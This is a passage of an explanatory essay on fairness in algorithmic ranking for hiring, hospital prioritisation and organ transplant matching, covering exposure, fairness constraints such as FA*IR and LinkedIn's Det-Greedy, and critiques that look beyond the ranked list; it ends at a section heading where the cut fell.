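# The limits of technical fixes for fair ranking in hiring and health care

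## How people are ranked for jobs and for medical care

A ranking system is software or a formula that orders people by a score, so that those near the top are considered or served first. Employers use ranking systems to sort job applicants. Health systems use them to decide which patients to call in for extra care, whom to operate on first and who should be offered a donated organ. The score often comes from a machine-learning model trained on past records, but it can also come from a points table that a nurse could add up on paper. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" just as broadly for health care, covering everything from an age threshold for breast screening to an AI model that reads retinal scans.

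Employers and hospitals rank people because more come to them than they can handle at once. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025). *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring tool on six months of data from a large European job platform, covering nearly 1.78 million applications for 8,429 vacancies, or about 211 per vacancy.

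Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have written algorithms that reorder ranked lists of people to satisfy a fairness rule, such as a minimum share of women in the top places. How much the new order affects the people on the list depends on what happens before and after the sorting.

### From application to decision

Imagine an accountant who applies for a job at a large company, and a man with failing kidneys who needs a transplant.

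The accountant and the kidney patient can be ranked only if they enter the candidate pool, which is the set of people who reach the stage where ranking starts. The accountant enters it only if she hears of the vacancy, and software can affect whether she does. Fabris and colleagues call this stage sourcing, and it includes the systems that deliver job advertisements, recommend openings to job seekers and suggest contacts on professional networks. The kidney patient enters the pool only if a transplant hospital accepts him as a candidate. The hospital then enters his blood type, medical urgency and other data into the computer network of UNOS, the non-profit organisation that matches donated organs with patients in the United States. When a kidney becomes available, the network first removes everyone whom blood type, body size or another medical factor rules out for that organ, as UNOS's *How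 we match organs* explains.

A ranking orders people by a number called a relevance score, such as predicted job fit or predicted medical need. The company's software might compare the accountant's CV with the job description and return a score of 0.83. Nobody can measure in advance how good an accountant she would be, so the designers of a predictive score have to choose something that the records do contain, such as the ratings managers gave to earlier employees or how long those employees stayed. The measurable quantity that a score predicts is called the target variable, and it may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. Fabris and colleagues warn that hiring data contain measurement errors that affect some groups more than others, and that these errors are most critical in the target variables. In a well-known case from health care, an American algorithm predicted patients'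 costs as a proxy for their needs, which made Black patients look healthier than equally ill White patients.

Volunteer committees of transplant professionals, organ recipients, donor families and others draft the policy that ranks patients for kidney transplants. A national board approves it, and UNOS programs it into the transplant network's computer system. The ranking is based on waiting time, immune compatibility, distance from the donor hospital, expected survival benefit, whether the patient is a child and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Some of these factors are facts and some are predictions, but people decided how much weight to give each one, and no amount of data could settle that question.

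The system then ranks the candidates. The accountant might be number 14 of 211. The kidney patient appears on a list that UNOS calls a match run. According to UNOS's *Is it really a list*, the network draws up a new match run for each organ that becomes available. He may be third today and fortieth next week without any change in his health.

People then use the ranked list differently in hiring and in transplant care. A recruiter can open profiles in any order or stop after the first ten. An applicant's position still matters because people tend to focus on the top entries in a list and choose from them regardless of merit, a habit researchers call position bias. For kidney patients, position matters because the rules require offers to go out in the order of the match run. Each patient's medical team then accepts or declines the offer.

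Somebody is then chosen. For the accountant, this takes several steps (a shortlist, interviews, perhaps a background check and a salary offer), and software may play a part in each. In a simple model of this process by He and colleagues, the system computes a score, the score determines a rank, and human evaluators see both when they decide. The model is useful because it treats the human decision as a separate step, in which evaluators can depart from the ranking.

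Hiring and treatment decisions can also affect later rankings. If the company hires the accountant, her manager will rate her, and she will stay or leave. Those records can become training data for the next scoring model, which Fabris and colleagues describe as a feedback loop from the last stage of hiring to the first. If a manager underrates her because of her age, that error can affect how the model scores later applicants. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a similar loop in medicine, where decisions that rely on a biased algorithm affect care and the data used to build later algorithms. If the kidney patient's team declines an offer, he keeps waiting, and his waiting time counts in later match runs.

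### Why an order differs from a yes or no

Much of the research on fair algorithms began with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. A decision based on a fixed standard can approve everyone who meets it, but moving one person up a ranking pushes someone else down. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, call a high position a constrained resource. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that matching candidates to a job produces an ordered shortlist, not a separate decision on each person, so definitions of fairness made for yes-or-no decisions apply only imperfectly.

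A person's rank depends on everyone else in the pool, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. An accountant who scores 0.83 could rank first in a weak field and fiftieth in a strong one. Employers often turn a ranking into a yes or no by interviewing the top ten, but the score needed to make the top ten depends on who else applies.

Small differences in score can also lead to large differences in exposure, the attention a person can expect to receive because of their place in a list. Patro and colleagues give a toy example with four equally suitable workers, whom a model scores 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 because its historical data are biased. The first two workers belong to a "blue" group and the last two to a "red" group. Suppose the employer's attention halves with each step down the list, from 0.5 for first place to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The blue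 workers together receive 0.75 and the red workers 0.1875, so a gap of 0.02 in average score becomes a fourfold gap in exposure.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly attention fades down the list. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) assume a gentler decline in an example with three men who score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women who score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. They report that the women get 30% less exposure than the men, though the decline they specify gives about 45%. Either figure is far out of proportion to the 0.03 difference in average scores. Both examples are invented, so they show only what position bias could do, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly real recruiters follow a list.

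Researchers who want to limit this effect usually compare groups. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which the law restricts discrimination, though computer scientists, including Singh and Joachims, sometimes use the term more loosely. A fairness constraint is a mathematical rule that a ranking must satisfy, such as a minimum share of a protected group among the top ten, or exposure for each group in line with its average relevance. The usual measures of ranking quality can't replace such a rule, because a system can place good candidates near the top on average while consistently demoting one kind of candidate.

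A fairness constraint on a ranking governs the list, whereas outcome fairness concerns who is finally shortlisted, hired, treated or transplanted. He et al. therefore measure three things separately: input fairness (the make-up of the candidate pool), output fairness (what the model produces) and outcome fairness (actual hiring). A hiring process can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another. A company could receive applications from equal numbers of men and women, see five women in the top ten, and hire only men. It could also hire women in exact proportion to their share of applicants after its advertisements had reached hardly any women.

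### Equality and equity

People who agree that a ranking should be fair may still disagree about whether it should be equal, giving everyone the same treatment, or equitable, taking account of unequal starting points. For example, starting mammography at 40 for every woman is equal treatment. However, Chakradeo and colleagues cite American research which found that screening would have to begin ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to reach similar detection rates. A single starting age therefore leaves more cancers undetected among Black patients. Setting two ages is more equitable, but it means treating patients differently by race, which many people find objectionable in itself.

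Hiring presents the same choice. A scoring formula that awards points for unbroken years of experience applies one rule to every applicant, but it gives lower scores to those who took time out to raise children. An employer could keep the formula, stop awarding points for unbroken experience, or move the affected applicants up the ranking by some amount. Many fairness constraints in effect do the last of these.

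Patient rankings mostly treat people equally regardless of their social circumstances. UNOS states that income, insurance coverage and celebrity play no part in transplant priority. This prevents patients from buying a place, but it also means that a patient made sicker by poverty gets no extra priority in the match run unless the medical data reflect the sickness. *Tackling health inequalities on NHS waiting lists* (2023), a study by the King's Fund, an English health think tank, found that hospitals using AI to prioritise waiting patients had widened the range of clinical factors they considered, but it found no examples of hospitals including social or demographic factors.

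### How common such rankings are

The available figures measure ranking only indirectly. Most large employers run an applicant tracking system, which is software for collecting, filtering and ranking job applications. Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) found one at 487 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or 97.4%. The share has barely changed since 2018. Jobscan sells CV tools to job seekers and has an interest in their worrying about such software, but its method, inspecting each company's careers page, is simple. However, a company can own the software and still have someone read every application. Jobscan also quotes a 2021 Harvard Business School survey in which more than 90% of employers said that they initially filter or rank candidates. This is closer to a measure of ranking, although it doesn't separate ranking from filtering.

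Far fewer employers report using AI for this purpose. SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that use AI in human resources, and 27% in organisations that use it for recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources. In April 2026, SHRM listed CV screening and matching among the most common recruiting uses. The gap between 97% and 27% is less surprising given that the surveys cover different employers and that a tracking system can sort people by keywords or years of experience without AI. The share of large companies that rank applicants in some form probably lies between the two figures and, judging by the Harvard survey, closer to 97%.

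Risk scores are now common in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the federal health-technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here includes any statistical model that classifies patients or gives each a risk score. Of the hospitals that used it, 87% did so to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, which is roughly six in ten of all hospitals surveyed. About half of the hospitals invited to the survey replied. Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Risk scores become a ranking when, for example, a care team with forty free places phones the forty patients with the highest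 scores.

In England, NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Region-wide AI deal to help tackle waiting lists across nine NHS trusts* describes a tool from the company C2-Ai that assesses 250,000 patients a week and suggests priorities to surgical teams, who make the final decisions. According to a document that NHS Cheshire and Merseyside released, the tool gives a suggested priority code for each waiting patient, along with the risks of death and complications and how those risks would change if surgery were delayed. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside also promises large benefits in the announcement.

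Transplantation is the oldest and strictest of the cases described here. The United States recorded 49,064 transplants in 2025. Some of these organs came from living donors, most of whom give to someone they know, but a deceased donor's organ normally reaches its recipient through a match run.

### Three positions

Scholars and practitioners who object to unfair rankings disagree about what to fix. They take three broad positions, and a person can hold more than one.

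- **Correct the ranking.** Because a ranking system hands out exposure, and exposure shapes a person's chances, its designers should build a fair distribution of exposure into the sorting itself, as Singh and Joachims propose.
- **Change the selection process around it.** Because a good place in a list helps only if the surrounding steps turn it into a job or a treatment, reformers should judge and redesign the whole path from pool to outcome, a view close to that of Patro and colleagues.
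- **Change the institution that uses it.** Because employers and health systems decide what a ranking is for, how many places there are and who may object, lasting fairness requires different rules, resources and rights inside those institutions.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Correcting the list helps a lot if recruiters choose more women whenever more women appear near the top, but does little if recruiters skip over them. Reordering the list also assumes that the scores mean roughly what they should, and it cannot help people who never entered the pool. Other disagreements are about who should decide what counts as merit or need (engineers, managers, clinicians, courts or the people on the list), and whether an institution should divide its forty places more fairly or pay for sixty.

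## The case for correcting the ranking itself

A ranking can treat people unfairly even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose two accountants are equally suited to a job. The list must put one above the other, and because of position bias, every employer who opens it pays more attention to the higher one. Better data would not help the lower-ranked accountant, because her score is already accurate.

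Singh and Joachims trace the habit of sorting strictly by score to the Probability Ranking Principle, a 1970s rule for document search that puts the items most likely to be relevant first. This serves the person searching, but job applicants, unlike library books, lose something when they are ranked last. Singh and Joachims therefore argue that a ranking should be fair to the people on it as well as useful to the person searching. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) treats searchers' attention as a resource that a ranking distributes. On this view, an engineer who leaves a list in score order is also deciding who gets attention. The paper argues that each person should get a share in proportion to their worthiness.

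There are also practical reasons to correct the list at the very end, after the scoring, which the LinkedIn engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) give in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. A re-ranking step works with any scoring model, and engineers can add it without rebuilding the rest of the system. It also comes after the business rules that remove some candidates, such as people who already work for the recruiter's company, so those rules can't undo it. In their experience, re-ranking is easier than cleaning the training data, where many other variables are correlated with a person's sex. They still see value in cleaning the data and describe re-ranking as a "fail-safe".

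The rules that researchers have proposed for the corrected list either count people or measure exposure.

### Counting people in every prefix

Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, show with an example why it matters who appears in each prefix of a ranking, meaning its first k entries for any k. A university will interview the top four of eight applicants, four of whom are women. Ranking by score puts one woman in the top four. Replacing a man with the next-highest-scoring woman makes the four proportional, but the order is two men followed by two women. The university interviews in ranked order, so both women are interviewed last. Requiring proportional shares in every prefix changes the order to man, woman, man, woman.

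FA\*IR, an algorithm by Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, sets a minimum for every prefix but makes an allowance for luck. Imagine filling each place by tossing a weighted coin that picks someone from the protected group with probability p. Nobody could call this process biased, yet it will sometimes put few protected candidates near the top. FA\*IR therefore rejects a list only when the number of protected candidates is so low that the coin would rarely produce it. A list passes if, for every prefix,

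F(x; k, p) > α

where x is the number of protected candidates in the first k places, F is the probability that k tosses pick x or fewer of them, and α is a threshold such as 0.1. With p = 0.3, the chance of six places in a row without a protected candidate is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, which passes. The chance of seven in a row is about 0.08, which fails. The rule thus requires one protected candidate by seventh place, and a second only by twelfth.

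The algorithm builds the list in three steps:

1. Sort the protected candidates and the other candidates into two queues, each in order of score.
2. Calculate the minimum number of protected candidates for every prefix.
3. Fill the places from the top. If the minimum requires a protected candidate in the next place, take the best one left. Otherwise take whoever has the highest score in either queue.

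A fair list can fail the test by chance at any prefix, so the designers lower α to keep the overall risk of rejecting one at 10%. This makes the rule much weaker near the top. For a list of 100 people with p = 0.3, they lower α to 0.022, and the rule requires no protected candidate before eleventh place. An employer who interviews the top ten could comply with FA\*IR and interview nobody from the protected group.

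Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues tried the algorithm on several sets of records, including about 18,000 people scored by COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. They listed the 1,000 people least likely to reoffend, as if for a pardon. African Americans made up 51% of the records but only 25% of the list when it was ranked by score alone. FA\*IR with p = 0.5 raised their share to 46%. A standard measure of ranking quality, which gives more weight to high scores near the top, fell only from 1 to 0.986. This overall figure does not show that some people dropped a long way, by as many as 319 places. It also treats the COMPAS scores as accurate. If those scores are biased against African Americans, part of the measured drop in quality is not a real loss.

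FA\*IR does not establish whether a ranking needs correcting. It assumes the user already knows this and will supply p, perhaps from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. The paper also acknowledges that the scores may reflect past discrimination, giving the example of Black pilots who have fewer flight hours because airlines gave them fewer chances to fly.

LinkedIn's algorithm, Det-Greedy, makes no allowance for luck. It starts from a target share p for each group and applies both a minimum and a maximum to every prefix:

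⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number from the group in the first k places ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

The brackets mean rounding down on the left and rounding up on the right. At each place, the algorithm checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate available from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate available from any group still below its maximum. A 30% target requires at least one member of the group by fourth place, two by seventh and three by tenth.

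Geyik and colleagues proved that Det-Greedy always meets its minimums when there are two or three groups. With four or more, it can miss one because two groups can need the same place at once. This limitation matters in practice, since combining three gender categories with three age bands already makes nine groups. Geyik and colleagues also designed a variant that can go back and rearrange earlier places, and proved that it meets the minimums for any number of groups.

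Computer scientists are still improving such algorithms. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) covers merging several rankings of the same people, as when five interviewers each submit their own order. It gives an efficient method for finding the best possible fair list of the top k candidates. For a ranking of everyone, it guarantees a result within twice the optimum, down from three times for the best earlier method.

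### Sharing out exposure

Counting rules treat all the places within a prefix alike. Singh and Joachims instead attach an amount of attention to each place and regulate how much of it each group receives. They also let the order vary from one viewing to the next, so that two equal candidates can each come first half the time. The exposure of candidate i is then

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) × v(j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that the system puts candidate i in place j, and v(j) is the attention that place j receives. The system looks for the probabilities that put the most relevance near the top while satisfying a fairness constraint. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The system then breaks the table of probabilities down into a set of ordinary lists, each with its own probability, and shows the employer one of them at random. Any single list may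 be lopsided, because the fairness holds only on average over many viewings.

Singh and Joachims offer several constraints because they doubt that one definition of fairness suits every use. The simplest gives each group the same average exposure. In their example of three men and three women with nearly equal scores, it reduced ranking quality by less than half of one percent. But it ignores relevance. If the women's scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, the system would produce the same lists, with someone unsuitable in roughly every second place.

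A more demanding version makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. By this standard, sorting the six applicants by score gave the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. Another version does the same for each group's expected clicks. Both versions depend on the scores being right. Singh and Joachims assume that they know each person's true relevance, but they acknowledge that in practice a model has to estimate it and that the estimates may be biased. A proportional rule would carry that bias into how it divides exposure.

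Biega and colleagues apply proportionality to individuals, over a series of rankings. For any two people A and B, they want

total attention to A ÷ total relevance of A = total attention to B ÷ total relevance of B

The system keeps running totals of the attention each person has received and the attention their relevance would justify. For each new ranking, it chooses the order that most reduces the gaps between the two while keeping ranking quality above a set minimum. People who have received too little attention move up when they are nearly relevant enough for a higher place.

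Biega and colleagues tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance scores and an assumed pattern of attention. When they repeated one ranking 20,000 times in order of relevance, unfairness grew steadily. When they reordered the listings with no quality floor, it returned almost to zero at regular intervals. If only the top place received attention, the interval was as long as the list, or 1,728 rankings in Geneva. Strict quality floors limited the gains, and in an artificial data set where relevance dropped steeply, a floor of 50% or more prevented any improvement.

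This approach suits people who appear in many similar rankings, such as Airbnb hosts or freelancers on a job platform. It offers much less to an accountant who applies once for one vacancy. The employer can't make up for her low ranking the next month, because someone else will have the job by then.

### Ten candidates under two rules

The choice of rule matters. For example, if ten people apply for a job, the three from a smaller group might all score below the other seven. With targets of 30% and 70%, Det-Greedy then puts the three at ranks 4, 7 and 10, the lowest places that the 30% minimum allows.

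A common assumption is that exposure at rank r is 1/log₂(1 + r). First place then receives 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. The three candidates from the smaller group receive 0.43, 0.33 and 0.29, an average of 0.35, while the other seven average 0.50. The list satisfies the counting rule in every prefix, but members of the smaller group get 30% less exposure on average than the rest.

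Moving the three to ranks 2, 5 and 7 almost closes the gap. The table compares these two lists with two others for which the rules also give different results. The FA\*IR column uses p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, without the adjustment for multiple tests.

| Ranks of the smaller group | Average exposure, smaller group | Average exposure, others | 30% minimum, rounded down | FA\*IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | passes | passes |
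| 2, 5, 7 | 0.45 | 0.46 | passes | passes |
| 7, 9, 10 | 0.31 | 0.52 | fails | passes |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.53 | 0.42 | fails | passes |

Exposure rules are not always stricter than counting rules. In the last list, the smaller group has more exposure on average than the others because one member is in first place. Its other two members are at the bottom, which the counting rule detects but the average misses. Singh and Joachims recognise this weakness and note that a designer could add constraints for smaller groups, or even for individuals.

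Applying a proportional rule also requires the scores. Under such a rule, the list with ranks 4, 7 and 10 would be acceptable if the smaller group's average relevance were about 30% lower than the others', but would have to change if the difference were slight.

Which rule suits an employer depends on how people read the list. If a recruiter interviews all ten candidates and ignores their order, the four lists are equivalent. If she stops after three, she sees nobody from the smaller group on the list with ranks 4, 7 and 10, and one person on the list with ranks 2, 5 and 7. Moving the three up to ranks 2, 5 and 7 also pushes six of the other seven candidates down by one or two places, below people with lower scores. Whether this wrongs them depends on whether the scores reflect real differences in ability.

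### LinkedIn's deployment

In 2018, LinkedIn tested Det-Greedy in LinkedIn Recruiter, which recruiters use to search for and message members. For each search, the system counted the men and women among all members who met the recruiter's criteria and used their shares as targets. If 48,000 women and 32,000 men matched, it aimed for 60% women and 40% men in every prefix of the results.

The experiment lasted three weeks and involved hundreds of thousands of users. LinkedIn randomly chose half of them to see the reordered results. The other half saw candidates in the order of the model's scores, which LinkedIn had designed to predict a successful hire. Geyik and colleagues report that the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number members answered positively each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was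 statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the reordering to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The rise from 33% to 95% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test is strict. A search counts as representative only if both genders meet their minimum in every prefix of the list. When the targets are 50% each, the two genders must be exactly equal in number after two places, after four, after six and so on. If a coin toss decided the gender at each place, a list of ten would pass only about 3% of the time, so a list can easily fail without any bias.

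LinkedIn's other measure, skew, better shows the size of the change. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the results to its target share, so 0 means the group is exactly on target. For the worse-off gender in the top 100 results, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011. If these are natural logarithms, as in the paper's definition, that gender typically had about 77% of its target share before the change and 99% after it. A worked example in the same paper uses base-ten logarithms, which would put the starting point at about 55%. Either way, the reordering nearly eliminated the shortfall.

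The experiment shows that a large company can correct the gender balance of its search results without any visible loss of business. It shows much less about the effect on women's careers, because LinkedIn did not report interviews, job offers or hires, and did not break down its message totals by gender. Those totals could have stayed the same because recruiters wrote to more women and found them just as suitable, or because recruiters scrolled past the women the system had moved up. User studies of Det-Greedy, in which people choose from its reordered lists, can help distinguish these possibilities.

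The system's design also limited what it could correct. It inferred members' gender, and any errors would have affected both the targets and the reported results. The targets also depended on the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter asked for ten years of experience and few women had it, the target for women fell, and a list with few women could still count as representative.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

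LinkedIn changed the order of results for every recruiter at once, which no training course could do for recruiters' judgement. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a broader argument of this kind, though it is mainly about American discrimination law and deals more with the scoring model than with reordering its results. It argues that human discrimination is hard to prove, whereas a scoring model results from a few identifiable choices that outsiders can examine. It also argues that the model has no motives of its own and that people can correct the faults they find. Each of these claims is open to objection.

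Human discrimination is hard to prove because managers may lie about their reasons or not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers in Boston and Chicago gave 50% more callbacks to CVs with white-sounding names than to identical CVs with African-American-sounding names. The result is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it can't establish why a particular employer rejected a particular person. Still, the argument compares a well-documented algorithm with a manager who goes by gut feeling. An employer could also require managers to write down their criteria and score each candidate against them, which would leave a record to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that bias has most influence where decisions are unstructured.

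To show where discrimination can enter a scoring model, they distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" produces the screener from past data. People choose the outcome to predict, the information to use and the training procedure, including which past cases to learn from. The trainer then builds the screener mechanically. Any discrimination by the system must therefore come from those choices, and any gap between groups that the choices don't explain reflects differences that existed beforehand.

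But people also disagree about those differences. Suppose a hostile workplace has lowered the performance of the women who work there. The firm's records may be accurate, and a model trained on them will predict lower performance from the next woman who applies. Breaking down the gap cannot settle whether it is fair to count that prediction against her. The records also cover only the people the firm hired. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women, so the only women he hires are those who interviewed badly. A model trained on his choices would underrate women in general. They call this the selective labels problem and say that researchers have given it little systematic attention.

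Software's clearest advantage is that it can be inspected. An investigator who has the screener can change one detail of an application, run it again and see whether the score moves, which she can't do with a manager's decision. She can also train a new model on the same data and check whether the firm's version is suspiciously worse. But she needs the stored data, the trainer and the screener, and the firm may not have kept them or may refuse to hand them over. Vendors often protect their models as trade secrets, and a system that learns continuously may leave no copy of the version that rejected a given applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require detailed records, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

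Changing one detail at a time can also miss the problem. If a model never receives an applicant's sex but relies on something closely correlated with it, switching "female" to "male" does not change the score.

A model can produce discriminatory results even though, as Kleinberg and colleagues write, an algorithm has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". In one of their examples, a firm's customers buy more from white salespeople. A model that predicts sales will then favour white applicants, and the firm will be breaking the law just as if a manager had favoured them. A model that predicts managers' ratings will likewise reproduce the managers' prejudices, and correcting it means changing the target variable.

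People can correct some faults in a ranking by giving the model data on sex or race. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of managers whose ratings of men are informative but who give every woman the lowest rating. A model without data on sex has to treat all the ratings alike and so underrates the women, while a model with those data can learn that the ratings predict sales only for men and disregard them for women. In a simulation of college admissions based on a national sample of American teenagers, a model that used race could admit a substantially larger share of Black students at the same average grades. People can also have a model produce several rankings, each with a different share of a group near the top, and compare the predicted loss in sales or grades.

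Many employers cannot make this kind of correction, however, because they lack the demographic data or may not lawfully use them. Kleinberg and colleagues note that race-conscious efforts to raise a group's share would face serious legal problems in the United States, which complicates any fairness constraint based on race. The predicted costs also depend on the target variable. If a model underestimates how much women will sell, it will exaggerate the cost of ranking them higher.

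The largest benefit that Kleinberg and colleagues cite comes from criminal justice. An earlier study of pretrial detention decisions in New York, by some of the same researchers, found that an algorithm could in principle allow 42% fewer people to be jailed with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would gain most, because they made up nine in ten jail inmates. This benefit comes from more accurate prediction, without any fairness constraint, and it depends on judges following the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that people can reintroduce bias when they override a score, but point out that with proper records an investigator could at least see each override.

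## The case for changing the whole selection process

Many researchers accept that fairness constraints can help but think that fixing the ranked list alone is not enough. An accountant's place in one employer's list is only one of the things that decide whether she gets a job.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made the general case for this view in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They had worked on fair machine learning themselves, and they objected to the field's method more than to any particular algorithm. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment, so nobody can call software fair without considering the people and institutions around it. They describe five "traps" for designers who leave out that context. Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, but each trap also has a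 counterpart in hiring or health care.

### Five traps

Designers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system they want to make fair. A vendor might promise a court that racial gaps will stay below some limit if judges use certain risk thresholds. The promise fails if judges don't always follow the software, or if they overrule it more often for some defendants than others. LinkedIn's guarantee of representative search results has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover which candidates recruiters contact.

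The portability trap occurs when people reuse a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but a hiring rule that gives men and women proportional shares of the top places makes most sense if they are about equally suited to the job. If a hospital applied the same rule to a surgical waiting list on which the men were sicker, the rule could move less urgent patients ahead of more urgent ones.

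The formalism trap is treating fairness as a formula. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring test needs scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Computer scientists have turned this rule into a measure of discrimination. But in law it is only a first step. The employer can then argue that the test is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can point to an equally effective test that discriminates less. People also can't use mathematics alone to decide which errors matter most. If a CV screen wrongly rejects the accountant, she loses her chance at the job, but if it wrongly passes her, the employer wastes an interview.

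A new tool can also change how people behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. They cite a sociologist's study of two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and the scanners led them to compete over who would run the machines and interpret the images. A tool can also shift an institution's goals towards what the tool measures. For instance, a score that predicts patients' risk of death could lead a surgical team to pay less attention to pain.

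Designers fall into the solutionism trap when they don't consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. For example, an employer with five qualified applicants can interview all five instead of using software to rank them.

Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They advise designers who go ahead to include at least one social element in their model, such as the recruiter's decisions, and to state what they have left out. This advice covers where to look for failures but doesn't establish how often they happen or how much harm they do.

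### Exposure is not the same as benefit

Patro and colleagues make a similar criticism of fair-ranking research and identify four gaps in it. One is that researchers measure exposure and assume it benefits people. In a toy example, places one to three in a list receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of an employer's attention. One employer sees a red worker followed by two blue ones, and another sees a blue worker followed by two red ones. Each group has a total exposure of 1, so the rankings are fair by that measure. But the second employer is prejudiced, ignores the blue worker and treats the two red workers as first and second. The red group then receives 1.5 units of real attention and the blue group 0.4. A high place is also worthless once the employer has filled the vacancy.

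In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) studied what people involved in hiring consider fair. They interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies. Jobindex's software recommends candidates to its recruiters, who shortlist some and invite them to apply.

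Most interviewees first defined fairness as equal treatment of qualified individuals, whatever their age, sex or origin. When Kaya and Bogers asked how to judge a list of 20 recommended candidates, many began comparing groups instead. A common suggestion was to check whether women's share of the list matched their share of the qualified people in the database. Only one person fully supported equal quotas.

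Several of the problems they described went beyond how candidates were ranked. Staff who dealt with client companies said that some clients didn't want women with small children or people close to retirement. Recruiters said that a heavy workload could make them miss suitable people, and one expected to get distracted at around the twentieth CV. Three job seekers thought fairness included a proper response from the employer, which reordering candidates can't provide. Sales managers wanted fairness for small companies too, so that they could reach the same qualified candidates as famous ones.

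The study is small and covers only one agency, where one of the two researchers works. It can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. In a survey that Kaya and Bogers used to find job seekers, 74 of 246 respondents said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and the cause they suspected most often was their age.

### How a head start grows

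A second gap concerns how one ranking affects another. Patro and colleagues consider the "first-exposed advantage" perhaps the most important of these effects. Early clicks and hires raise a person's score, and later users may choose someone because others already have.

Suppose two equally good bookkeepers, Ana and Ben, join a freelance platform where clients give them 100 jobs a month between them. When their records are equal, whoever is listed first gets 60 jobs and the other gets 40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Clients also favour whoever was busier the previous month, in proportion to the jobs each had. The ratio of Ana's jobs to Ben's is therefore multiplied by 1.5 in each month when Ana is first and divided by 1.5 in each month when Ben is. A coin toss puts Ana first, and the platform leaves her there for four months. It then notices the imbalance and puts Ben first for the next four.

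| Month | First in the list | Ana's jobs | Ben's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | Ana | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | Ana | 77 | 23 |
| 4 | Ana | 84 | 16 |
| 5 | Ben | 77 | 23 |
| 6 | Ben | 69 | 31 |
| 7 | Ben | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | Ben | 50 | 50 |
| Total | four months each | 546 | 254 |

After eight months, the two have had equal exposure, as rules like equity of attention require, but Ana has had more than twice as many jobs. If the platform had merely alternated them from month five, Ana would still be getting about 80 jobs in month eight. The size of the effect depends on how closely clients follow one another's choices. If clients ignored past jobs, Ana and Ben would each finish with 400. If the platform had alternated them from the first day, starting with Ana, her head start would not have compounded, and she would have finished with 440 jobs to Ben's 360. The example also supports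 correcting a ranking early.

One list on a site can also affect how much exposure items get from another. Patro and colleagues imagine a shop that recommends five products equally often. A fifth of the visitors to each product's page then move on to the "similar items" shown there. The products' final shares of exposure range from 16% to 24%, depending on how many other pages feature them. A job platform that suggests similar profiles could create a similar gap.

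### Strategy and noise

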